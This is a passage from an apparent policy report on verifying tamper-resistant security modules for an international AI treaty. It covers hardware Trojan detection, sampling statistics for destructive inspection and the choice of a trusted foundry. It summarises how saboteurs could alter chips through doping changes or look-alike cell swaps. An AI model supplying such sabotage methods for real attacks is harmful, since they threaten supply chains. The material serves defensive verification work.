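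Designers can prevent this confusion by excluding the look-alike cells, with little effect on the chip's size or power use. When the researchers told the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five 28-nanometre pairs, the processor grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. A foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble the cells that belong there. Two states designing a module should adopt this rule before they draw the layout, because they cannot apply it to a finished chip.

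### Changes to doping

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues argued that a saboteur could evade visual inspection. Manufacturers dope silicon with impurities to control how it conducts, and changing the doping of a few transistors can fix their output while every wire and outline stays the same. The chip would still match its layout under an optical microscope. In one example, the change made a random-number generator predictable to the attacker while it still passed its built-in tests.

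In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can detect the doping change that Becker and colleagues had described, which is invisible under an optical microscope. They took a chip whose function depended on this change and removed its layers down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors. Under the electron microscope, regions with different doping charged up differently and appeared lighter or darker, so the researchers could tell all the types apart.

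Cost is the main point still in dispute. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, which matches the formula above for four times the magnification. The paper describes detection as extremely difficult in practice for large designs in advanced processes. Dorschel and colleagues add that a saboteur can get a similar result without changing the doping, by swapping cells that look alike. However, a security module is small, and inspectors could limit the expensive images to its noise source, key storage and signature circuits. The 2013 argument is a good reason to require electron microscopy, but it does not show that inspection is hopeless.

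### The wiring, and how to speed up delayering

A check of the wiring has to include the metal layers. *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels* reports images taken at a resolution of 14.65 nanometres per pixel, with a scan time of three microseconds per pixel. At those settings, scanning one square millimetre of one layer takes about five hours. Ten layers would take about two days, plus the time to remove each layer evenly without damaging the next. Software traced the wires and vias on one of the layers, but people still had to check and correct the result.

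Some modern chips have up to 100 layers, so inspecting them one after another could take too long for a treaty. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to work in parallel:

- *Across layers.* The laboratory takes as many copies of the chip as there are layers, strips each copy down to a different layer and photographs them all at once.
- *Across copies.* It photographs the same layer on several chips at the same time. It needs several pictures of each layer anyway, to remove noise.
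- *Within a layer.* It uses a microscope with many electron beams, or cuts the chip into slices and photographs those separately. Machines that draw masks already use 260,000 beams each, although they write patterns and do not photograph them.

All three need more equipment, and the first also destroys more chips. Because the first combines images of different chips into one picture, it could also miss a Trojan that the factory put in only some of the copies. The laboratory might photograph the layer the Trojan alters on a clean copy.

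Inspectors can also save time by scanning only the security circuit. Caliptra, for example, would be a tiny part of a large AI chip. But Baker and colleagues warn that the circuit could be a decoy, a perfect copy of the published design that the rest of the chip does not use. Inspectors would have to follow the wires leaving the circuit far enough to confirm that it controls startup and signs the reports.

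### Inspection that leaves the chip working

Delayering destroys the chip, so a chip that inspectors have photographed this way can never go into service. Several other methods can examine a chip without destroying it, but they show less detail or cost more.

| Method | Finest detail | What it covers | Cost | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscopy | About 10–15 nm per pixel | Transistors and all wiring; doping with extra work | Days per chip; millions of dollars for an advanced microscope | No |
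| X-ray imaging | About 15 nm at a synchrotron | All wiring in three dimensions, but a very small volume at this detail | A machine the size of a building | In principle |
| Infrared imaging through the back | About 0.5–1 micrometre | The density of logic and part of the lowest metal layer | Low enough to check many chips | Yes |
| Power or timing fingerprints | No picture; misses very small changes | The whole chip, but only circuits that affect the measurement | Low, once a trusted baseline exists | Yes |

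X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so they can record the whole stack of wiring. In 2017 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland mapped part of a commercial processor in three dimensions at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The team had to cut the sample out of the chip, and it was only about ten micrometres wide, so covering one square millimetre would take about 10,000 such samples. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that only some countries have. Dorschel and colleagues observe that X-ray methods so far either need a synchrotron or lack resolution. Puschner and colleagues, quoted in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, considered X-rays more promising for the future than delayering, but still at an early stage.

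**Infrared light** also passes through silicon, but metal blocks it. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang used this in a method called IRIS (Infra-Red, In-Situ), which photographs a working chip through its back. According to Flashbots, the picture shows the gaps in the lowest metal layer, and therefore where the logic is, but not what the individual transistors look like or how the upper layers connect them. The wavelength of the light limits the detail:

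$$d \approx \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

Here *d* is the smallest distance between two points that the microscope can separate, λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of about one micrometre and a lens in air, for which NA is less than 1, *d* is at least half a micrometre. The average cell in Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres across. Infrared imaging could not distinguish gates of that size from one another, but it could reveal a patch of logic where the layout has none.

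That may be enough to catch some useful Trojans. Flashbots estimates that a circuit triggered by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates. These would fill a square about eight micrometres wide if packed together at the density of the 28-nanometre chip. A careful saboteur would scatter them or alter existing gates instead. Flashbots therefore proposes combining IRIS with electrical tests and with designs that force a Trojan to be large, for example by duplicating circuits so that an attacker has to alter every copy.

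IRIS works only if the back of the silicon is accessible. Wafer-level packages have no moulded case and leave it bare. Huang's Baochip-1x, a security chip with mostly open logic, comes in one. However, tamper-detecting meshes and hard coatings cover the same surface, which is a drawback for a treaty. The two states could photograph every module before sealing it in its enclosure while both sides watch, but they could not easily repeat the inspection later.

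**Fingerprints** are measurements of how much power a chip draws or how long its signals take. An added circuit, such as a Trojan, changes both slightly. According to *Two Countermeasures*, the smallest Trojan these measurements can usually detect is 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip, or 100 to 1,000 gates in a design with a million. Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) consider Trojans added at the factory too small and stealthy to be found by power measurements or ordinary tests, and propose laser imaging of the logic states inside the chip instead.

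In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on power measurements from good microcontrollers so that it flags those that behave differently. They present this as a quick screening stage between simple function tests and forensic methods that take days or weeks per device. For a treaty, screening could pick out suspicious modules for delayering, but passing it would be only weak evidence that a module matches its published design.

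*Hardware Trojan Power & EM Side-Channel dataset* identifies two weaknesses of fingerprints. A Trojan that stays inactive during the measurement may leave no trace, and the method usually needs a trusted chip for comparison. In 2007, researchers at IBM proposed solving the second problem by measuring several chips, taking some of them apart to confirm that they were clean, and using the measurements of those chips as the baseline for the rest. Two states could use this method to compare the modules they install with the ones they destroy during inspection, within the limits of what a fingerprint can detect.

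### What a perfect image would leave open

Even if every transistor and wire in a chip matches the published design, the factory could still have kept a copy of the chip's private key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) separates the assumption that the manufacturer followed the design from the assumption that nobody learned the root key while making the chip. Better microscopes cannot detect that a key was copied, because copying leaves no physical mark.

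The design can reduce this risk by having the chip generate its own key from electrical noise. No outside machine then has to supply one, and the two states can delay this step until the module has left the factory. Chips commonly store keys in fuses, but fuses change shape when they store data, so a prover who opens the module may be able to read them under a microscope. Bellemare prefers a physical unclonable function, a circuit that recreates the same key at every startup from tiny, uncontrollable differences between transistors. It stores no key while the power is off, and opening the chip should disturb it, though Bellemare admits that its security limits need more study. Flashbots favours using both sources together, so that an attacker has to obtain two secrets.

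How inspectors can check firmware depends on the memory that stores it. Some read-only memories hold code as a physical pattern fixed at the factory. A laboratory can photograph this pattern and convert it back into code, which inspectors could compare bit by bit with the published version. Flash memory stores its contents as electric charge, which ordinary pictures do not show. The module's measurements can reveal altered firmware only if the first code it runs is genuine, since malicious startup code could report a false measurement of itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning the memory that holds the firmware, if possible only the part with the first startup code. The measurements could then cover everything that loads later.

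The inspectors also have to know which chip they have photographed. Flashbots points out that nothing links pictures of a destroyed chip to its identity. An accuser could alter a chip, photograph it and blame the manufacturer, or a manufacturer could submit a clean chip in place of a suspect one. Joint custody would make both tricks harder. Representatives of both states could watch the module sign a new random number, compare its public key with the register, and stay with it while the laboratory opens the package. They should look for a second chip inside, because the signature could have come from a hidden chip rather than the harmless one the inspectors photographed.

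Even then, the inspectors would know the condition of only one module, which the examination would have destroyed. How much they can infer about the others depends on how many modules they examine and who chooses which ones.

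## What inspecting a random sample of chips can show

Delayering destroys a module, so two rival states have to judge the modules they install by inspecting a sample of others. Sampling is normal in arms control, though usually because inspectors are short of time. According to Avenhaus and Canty, verification procedures usually involve checking a random sample of what the inspected party reports.

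*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors may need to confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips follow the intended design. The sample size they need depends mainly on how many chips a saboteur has altered.

### The chance of catching an altered chip

Suppose a production run contains *n* altered modules, and every module has the same probability *p* of going to the laboratory. One altered module escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

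$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. They give the same figure in a footnote but mislabel the formula as the probability that the sample contains no altered device, which is about 37%.

They would also let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sample, only one in 10,000 devices would be imaged, and the chance of catching a change that only the images reveal would be under 10%.

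Laboratories also miss some of the changes they look for. If a laboratory recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *pd*, and the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - (1-pd)^n$$

If *d* is 0.9, the 63% falls to about 59%. The table shows how many modules the two states would have to sample to have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip.

| Altered modules | Sampling rate if the laboratory misses nothing | Sampling rate if it misses one in ten | Modules destroyed out of 100,000 if it misses nothing |
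|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.33% | About 300 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 29% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 95% | Impossible | 95,000 |

The last case is impossible for the less reliable laboratory because it would have only a 90% chance of finding the altered chip even if it destroyed every module. Time is also a constraint, since Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours of microscope time for their 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, ten microscopes could examine 300 modules in about six weeks, but would need more than ten years for 26,000.

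If 300 modules chosen at random from 100,000 all match the design, it is unlikely that 1,000 or more of the others are altered. A sample of that size would include at least one altered module 95% of the time if 1,000 were altered, but only 26% of the time if 100 were, so the states could not rule out the smaller number.

The two states might accept a chance of detection well below 95%. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting gross defects as an example of a target for checking fresh nuclear fuel. Even that chance might deter a government that cheats only when it expects to go undetected. Spreading 1,000 altered modules over ten production runs would not help the government, as long as inspectors sampled every run at the same rate. The chance that inspectors miss all of them would still be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>.

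### Why a larger sample may not help

The formula with *d* treats each miss as separate bad luck, such as a speck of dust on one chip. But if a saboteur has swapped two gates that look identical under the microscope, the laboratory will miss the change in every copy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the saboteur has found such a blind spot. The overall chance of detection is then

$$P = 0.9\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]$$

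This gives 57% in the example of 1,000 altered modules, and the figure cannot exceed 90%, however many modules the laboratory destroys. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, make the equivalent assumption for nuclear inspections by treating measurement errors as systematic. They describe treating errors as random as less conservative. For security modules, examining part of the sample with a different method would be better than examining more chips in the same way.

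Lu and his co-authors also combine quick measurements of many items with accurate measurements of a few. The result of the formula depends only on the product *pd*, so a quick test that detects 1% of altered chips, applied to every module, is as useful as a perfect test applied to 1% of modules. The two states could photograph every module in infrared or measure its power use, then take apart a small random sample. They could not rely on the quick test alone, because a saboteur who knew the test could practise until the altered chips always passed.

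### Changes to the mask and swaps of single chips

A mask prints the same pattern repeatedly on every wafer, so if a saboteur alters the whole pattern, every chip has the change and any sample will include it. A laboratory with a 90% chance of recognising the change in one chip would have a 99% chance of recognising it in at least one of two, unless the change is in a blind spot. A mask change is also hard to keep secret. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know of one, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

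A small security chip does not fill a mask, so manufacturers put many copies side by side on each mask. A saboteur could alter just one copy. If the mask held 200 copies, the change would appear in 0.5% of the chips, and a random sample would need about 600 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Inspectors could do better by recording each chip's position on the mask and taking one chip from each of the 200 positions.

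They should also take some chips from every wafer, in case the foundry treated one wafer differently, for example by changing its doping. This need not require many chips, because a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 17,000 chips that are two millimetres square, so six wafers could supply 100,000 modules.

A saboteur at the assembly plant or the data centre can swap a single chip after manufacture. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting reprogrammable chips in American military systems, describes the most demanding class of attack it covers as a state-scale effort that affects only a subset of systems. Random sampling is least effective against this kind of attack.

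The NSA lists both physical inspection and checks of the chip's cryptographic identifier as defenses against malicious counterfeits. Inspectors could have every treaty module sign a random number, then compare its public key with the one recorded at the factory. This check does no damage, so *p* can be 100%. A swapped chip would pass only if the saboteur had copied the original's private key or hidden the original nearby to sign in its place.

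### How many altered modules a violation needs

Nuclear inspectors start with the size of the violation they want to detect. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the agency then calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to supply that quantity. They also show that an exact formula would reduce each calculated sample size by at most three items compared with the agency's present approximation.

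For security modules, the equivalent quantity is the number of altered modules needed for a violation. Aarne and Petrie think that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised devices, but that a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. A single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many Nvidia H100s, an AI chip from 2022, would complete hidden training runs of various sizes in one year at full speed. The table combines three of these figures with a sample of one module in 1,000, on the assumption that the cheater must alter every module in the cluster.

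| Size of the hidden run | H100s needed for one year | Chance of detection with one module per chip | Chance of detection with one module per eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 82 | 8% | 1% |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 314 | 27% | 4% |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | About 4,000 | 98% | 40% |

A small sample therefore protects well against the largest runs, but only if each AI chip has its own module. Faster chips reduce this protection because a cheater needs fewer of them for the same run. Real chips do not run at full speed all year, so a cheater needs more of them, which makes cheating easier to detect.

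If the two states distribute modules at random, a saboteur has to alter more of them. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, so that nobody can arrange to receive a compromised batch. Suppose A installs 100,000 modules, and 1,000 of them guard a model that B wants to steal. If B alters one module at the factory, there is a 1% chance that it will end up guarding the model. To have a 95% chance that at least one does, B would have to alter about 300. Inspecting a random sample of one in 1,000 modules would then have a 26% chance of catching at least one altered module, and inspecting one in 100 would have a 95% chance.

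Distributing modules at random does not stop an attacker from altering them after delivery, when the attacker can choose which server to target. It also does not help if A can later gather altered modules from several sites into one cluster. Inspectors would have to record where each module is and return at random times to check that it is still there and shows no sign of tampering.

Inspections that leave the hardware intact can cover many more modules than destructive ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere among ten million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year, each of which would involve reading a chip's logs and looking for physical tampering without taking the chip apart. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the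 IAEA had in 2021. Ilhan and colleagues argue for stronger checks on the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm, so inspectors could visit servers with the most valuable models more often.

### Drawing the sample together

The formulas hold only if nobody can keep the altered chips out of the sample. The manufacturer could hand over clean chips if it made the selection, and if B chose alone, A would worry that B knew which modules to avoid. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, the notes of a workshop on secure hardware, adds that buying spare devices and testing them is not enough, because the buyer might be working with the manufacturer and has to convince others as well as itself.

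The workshop outlined a public register, a random draw and a random distribution of the remaining chips, but did not arrive at a complete procedure. Two states could adapt its outline as follows:

1. *Registration.* The factory lists the serial number and public key of every finished module. Both states sign the list and lock the modules in a store that neither can open alone.
2. *Shared seed.* The states generate a random seed by the same hash-and-reveal method that they could use for the design's constants.
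3. *Draw.* They hash the seed with each module's serial number and select the module if the result is below an agreed limit.
4. *Custody.* The selected modules stay in joint custody from the store to the laboratory, where both states check them against the list.
5. *Release.* The states distribute the remaining modules at random.

For a hash with 256 bits, the rule in the third step is

$$H(\text{seed} \,\|\, \text{serial number}) < p \cdot 2^{256}$$

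Anyone can repeat this calculation and get the same selection. The factory has to finalize the serial numbers before it sees the seed. Otherwise, it could give its altered modules numbers that escape selection.

Cankaya and colleagues use a similar joint coin flip to produce random numbers for their network device. When states draw chips this way, the one that reveals its number last can calculate the result before anyone else. If the sample includes a module it has altered, it might claim a technical fault and ask for a new draw. If each draw has a 63% chance of detecting the cheating, one retry would raise the cheater's chance of escape from 37% to 60%. The agreement should therefore rule out retries. If one state fails to reveal its number, the agreement could let the other choose the sample.

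A purely random draw would make no use of information from informants. The workshop suggested letting whistleblowers name chips for analysis if they put down a deposit. Each state could also pick some modules on suspicion, without giving a reason. These targeted picks should be in addition to the random sample, because replacing half of the sample with them would halve *p*.

Each state would want its own laboratory to examine part of the sample, since it has little reason to believe a clean result from its rival. If B ignores the results from A's laboratory, B's assurance depends only on the modules its own laboratory examines. If 1,000 out of 100,000 modules were altered, each laboratory would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Together they would destroy about 600 modules, which is an acceptable loss for independent results.

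The workshop also proposed secretly adding deliberately altered chips to catch careless laboratories. These would provide a rough estimate of *d*. If a laboratory found 27 out of 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. The manufacturer would have to help make the altered chips, which creates a risk that one could end up in a data centre. Both states would have to account for every planted chip before releasing the others.

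### When the laboratories disagree

Even an honest laboratory sometimes raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one clean module in 1,000, a sample of 600 clean modules would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. A dishonest laboratory could invent a finding to delay the agreement or embarrass its rival. Inspection leaves the module unusable, so nobody can check a disputed finding by simply testing the module again.

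Workshop participants asked whether a laboratory could stop halfway through the analysis and keep the rest of the chip as evidence. A half-destroyed chip can no longer prove its identity, but joint custody would establish which module it came from. Representatives of both states could also hash each image as the microscope produces it, so that neither side could alter it later. Participants suggested carrying out the analysis in public, like some vote recounts.

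Other copies of the chip can settle a dispute about a mask change. If B reports an extra gate, A can examine the same place on another chip made from the same position on the mask. If both laboratories examine several such chips and none has the gate, the claim is false.

An alteration to one chip is much harder to confirm. The states could draw another 300 modules from the same production run, which would probably reveal a second altered chip if 1% of the run were affected. If they found none, their only evidence would be the images and remains of the original chip. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification authorities for chip manufacturing, one of which could examine this evidence. Neither state would have to trust that authority with the rest of the inspection.

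A practical rule would separate rejecting modules from accusing a state of cheating. Either state could reject a production run over one unexplained finding, and nobody would install those modules. To discourage false claims, the state that rejected the run could pay for its replacement unless further tests confirmed the finding. A formal accusation would need stronger evidence, because even finding a real Trojan does not show who inserted it. A might have inserted it to falsify reports, or B might have inserted it to spy on A or make A look guilty.

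## Who would manufacture the modules

The choice of manufacturer determines who has the chance to alter the modules, although inspecting a sample can reveal alterations. Two rival states could use a foundry in one of their own countries, a foundry in a third country, or one in each bloc. They could also split the manufacture of each chip between two foundries, or buy chips that a company made for other customers.

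### Why a security module can use an older process

Chip-making processes are named after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit into the same area. AI chips need the newest processes because they contain tens of billions of transistors. Ansari writes that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

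A security module mainly hashes, encrypts and signs small amounts of data, so it needs far fewer transistors than an AI chip. At the densities of the chips that Puschner and colleagues photographed, a million gates would take up about 0.65 square millimetres at 28 nanometres and 4.6 at 90. Either chip would be small and cheap. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, which at 90 nanometres would fill dozens of the largest chips that a lithography machine (which prints patterns on wafers) can produce.

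Chips of 28 nanometres and above are often called legacy chips. The Italian research institute IAI reports that they make up roughly 95% of the chips in a modern car. Many more countries have factories for legacy chips than for AI chips.

The quantities would be small too. If a wafer holds about 17,000 modules, a typical batch of 25 wafers would yield more than 400,000. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and making one module for each would take about 1,200 wafers. At roughly $3,000 per 28-nanometre wafer, the wafers would cost less than $4 million, and the masks would add $1 million or $2 million. Supervision and inspection could easily cost more than the wafers and masks.

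The two states have this freedom only if the module is a separate chip, because a block on the AI chip's die has to be made by the same foundry as the rest of the chip. A guarantee processor that inspects the AI chip's fastest traffic would probably also need a newer manufacturing process.

The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates for 100,000 modules.

| Arrangement | Whom the states have to trust | Cost | Earliest delivery |
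|---|---|---|---|
| One state's foundry, jointly supervised | Their own inspectors, and the locks and cameras those inspectors rely on | A few million dollars for chips, and as much again for supervision | One to two years |
| A foundry in a third state | Its staff and government, unless both states supervise it | Similar, plus the effort of obtaining export licences | One to two years, or more than five for a new factory |
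| A foundry in each bloc | Each state trusts its own | About double for masks and inspection | One to two years |
| Manufacture split between two foundries | Mainly the foundry that adds the wiring | High, because the two factories have to match their processes | Several years |
| Programmable chips from the open market | The chip's maker and the maker of its design software | Tens of millions of dollars | Months |
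| Processors from the 1970s and 1980s | Whoever establishes their age | Low per chip, but supply is uncertain | Months for a prototype |

### One state's foundry under joint supervision

Suppose A hosts the foundry and B's inspectors work inside it. Aarne and Petrie propose controls for each stage of production:

- The foundry's machines produce only the agreed design. Each machine needs authorisation from a representative of an international body before it can make anything else.
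- Cameras and on-site staff watch every facility, with, for example, one person from each major bloc present at all times. Access is strictly limited, and background checks look for links between employees and intelligence agencies.
- Someone other than the manufacturer tests every chip automatically. A random draw decides which chips go to which test site.
- Chips travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
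- Each buyer receives a random collection of finished devices, and security researchers can obtain randomly selected samples to attack.

An attacker would have to corrupt several machines without the inspectors noticing, put a Trojan into particular batches, and rig the draw so that those batches go to a test site the attacker controls. The altered chips would then have to escape the final sampling and imaging. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. They want the states to publish the procedures and pay teams, including intelligence agencies, to look for ways around them. Keeping the procedures secret would add little protection, since the participating states would know them anyway.

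These layers protect B only if A does not control all of them. If the foundry, the test sites and the computer that runs the draw were all in A's territory, A's security services could pressure the staff at each. To prevent this, the states could use a shared random seed for the draw and put a test site in each country.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) gives three months as the usual time for fabrication, so inspectors could watch the entire production run of a small module. Covering one post day and night takes about five people. If two states each staffed ten posts for three months, they would need about 100 inspectors in total, at a cost of perhaps $5 million.

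A lock on a lithography machine could check which mask is in use, but it would not stop someone from changing how the foundry dopes the silicon. Foundries already measure wafers between steps to catch manufacturing faults. At a workshop summarised by NIST (2026), Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to use these measurements to detect malicious tampering without destroying any chips. B's inspectors could collect the measurements themselves and compare them across batches. They would also need joint custody of the masks.

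Designers can leave a saboteur less room by packing the cells tightly or by filling the gaps near important circuits with cells whose removal would be detectable. Trippel and colleagues tested such defences on more than 60 layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. For each layout, they counted the ways to insert Trojans that other researchers had designed. Some defences had no effect, and others still left tens to thousands of ways to insert one. The researchers assume that the short production time puts pressure on the attacker, but under a treaty A would have helped to approve the layout and could start work on a Trojan long before the foundry received the order.

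Rekhi and colleagues explain why a separate party should test the chips. In their analysis, saboteurs can insert Trojans during design, integration or manufacturing, and a compromised test site can then let the altered chips through. A manufacturer's Trojans are easier to detect than a designer's because the manufacturer has to add circuits to a finished layout. Larger conspiracies can insert more Trojans, which raises the chance that one goes unnoticed.

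If both states have approved the layout, a conspiracy between the foundry and the test site becomes a more pressing concern than a dishonest designer. The NIST severity scale for Trojans does not rate this combination, because it covers only designers, integrators and manufacturers. Random allocation would make such a conspiracy harder. If each chip has an equal chance of going to A's site or B's, the chance that ten altered chips all go to A's is

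$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1\%$$

B's site would still miss a Trojan with a rare trigger, so its main value would be in catching cruder changes.

Supervision also has to cover the keys that sign firmware updates, and Baker and colleagues say the states would need a way to revoke those keys. After the chips leave the factory, a record of every handover could supplement the sealed packaging. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya describes a scheme in which each company in the supply chain signs a chip's electronic serial number when passing it on. These signatures show only who claims to have handled a chip, so inspectors from both states should sign too.

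### Tiers of assurance and neutral verifiers

Ilhan and colleagues also argue for layered protection, because no single countermeasure is sufficient. Their threat model covers design through manufacturing and highlights the attacks with the greatest impact. They would set the level of assurance by how critical a chip is, and give priority to the products and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage.

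Treaty modules would belong in the highest tier, because many other claims depend on their signatures. By the same principle, module production would need the most inspectors where the foundry prepares the masks and where the chips receive or create their keys. Much lighter checks could be enough for an ordinary power controller on the same circuit board.

Ilhan and colleagues combine their neutral verification authorities with ways to share manufacturing data without exposing companies' secrets. For example, an authority could confirm that a foundry's measurements stayed within agreed limits without sharing them with a rival company. They aim to give even geopolitical competitors a shared technical basis for measuring trust in hardware instead of assuming it.

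Petrie and colleagues doubted that the major powers would ever trust a neutral inspectorate with the details of their AI work. An inspectorate at an older foundry would see trade secrets, many of them decades old, but no AI models, so its access would be much less sensitive. Neutral inspection is therefore more realistic for manufacturing than for data centres, although each state would still want its own people on site.

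### The US Trusted Foundry programme

The United States has spent two decades trying to obtain trustworthy chips by vetting their manufacturers. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it centred on a contract with IBM, which officials considered the only US-based company able to supply trusted leading-edge chips. The programme later accredited other suppliers, but in 2015 IBM was still the only one with leading-edge production.

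That year IBM handed its chip factories over to GlobalFoundries, an American company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, had warned that future access to trusted chips was uncertain. GAO said this was partly because of the rising cost of leading-edge factories, which it put at several billion dollars each, and partly because the military buys too few chips to have much influence on the market.

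The Pentagon continued the arrangement with the new owner. Munoz reports in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* that the 2023 contract is worth $3.1 billion over ten years, with $17.3 million paid at the start. GlobalFoundries calls it the third consecutive ten-year contract between its trusted foundry team and the department. The contract averages $310 million a year but covers chips for many weapons and aerospace systems, so a single treaty module would cost far less.

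The programme gave the military a long-term supply of chips from vetted factories. But the US government accredits its own suppliers, so the chips are trusted only unilaterally. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) notes that, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying, outsiders cannot rule out that such factories insert Trojans for the US government. Domestic production does not guarantee the host's safety either. Matthew Hicks, who worked with Trippel on the study of layouts, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that foreign spies could recruit people in a domestic foundry.

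The US government also has its own foundries at Sandia National Laboratories and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022) gives their range as 350 to 90 nanometres and considers a dedicated government foundry below 90 nanometres infeasible. A small security module could be made within this range, so the Trusted Foundry programme's main difficulty, access to the newest processes, would hardly affect a treaty. However, Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory, so a Chinese inspector would have good reason to distrust it, as would Sandia to refuse the inspector entry.

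CSIS's *Trusted Chips* argues that "trusted" means different things to different parties and advises governments to agree on specific objectives. Two rivals could do this by requiring every module to match one approved layout and leaving the foundry's general reputation out of the agreement.

### Is any third state neutral?

A third country could host the foundry so that neither rival's government has direct power over the staff. The table lists some countries with older chipmaking processes.

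| Country | Example of a manufacturer | Main doubt about neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | UMC | China claims the island, and the United States arms it |
| South Korea and Japan | Samsung; Renesas | Both are US allies |
| Germany | X-FAB | NATO member |
| Israel | Tower | Close US security partner |
| Austria | ams-Osram | Outside NATO, but it applies EU export controls and sanctions |
| Singapore | GlobalFoundries and UMC plants | No formal alliance with either rival, but foreign companies own the plants and US warships use its port |
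| Malaysia | SilTerra | Non-aligned, but a Chinese fund bought 40% of the company in 2021 |
| India | A government laboratory at Mohali | Border dispute with China and growing defence ties with the United States |

Singapore and Malaysia look like the best candidates, but their official neutrality would not be enough to make a foundry there trustworthy. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, some of which chose it because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines. A government choosing a foundry would therefore need to examine its owners and staff as well as its location.

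A foundry also depends on chip-making equipment from other countries, much of it from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The United States claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, and since 2020 it has used that authority to stop foreign foundries from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. It could block deliveries from a foundry in Malaysia in the same way.

According to War on the Rocks, the Dutch company ASML is central to the US-led export controls because no other company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) proposes stricter controls, under which governments would normally refuse to license exports of lithography tools to China and ASML would face limits on servicing the older machines already there. If governments adopted this policy, a Chinese foundry making treaty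 modules could lose the maintenance it needs. China also has leverage, since it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths and restricted exports of them in 2025.

Some European strategists want Europe to have influence over the chip trade. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026) describes Europe as squeezed between price pressure in the market for older chips and export controls on advanced ones. It advises Europe to become indispensable in areas such as packaging, testing and certifying where chips come from. A treaty would need these services, but a country that provides them to gain leverage is not a neutral host.

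Similar doubts could arise about the verifiers. Aytunç Ilhan, lead author of the proposal for neutral authorities, works at ASML and previously worked at NATO headquarters, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His experience is valuable and does not count against the argument, but China would probably ask for its own engineers to help write the standards that such an authority applies.

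No country in the table is free of all these ties. A foundry in a third state still has an advantage, because a rival trying to corrupt it would have to work abroad and could not give orders to the staff. The two states could use the same locks and inspectors there as in a domestic foundry and write exemptions for equipment and deliveries into the agreement. They should choose an existing factory, because Hicks expected new American factories to take at least five years from funding to first chips.

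### A foundry in each bloc, or two foundries for one chip

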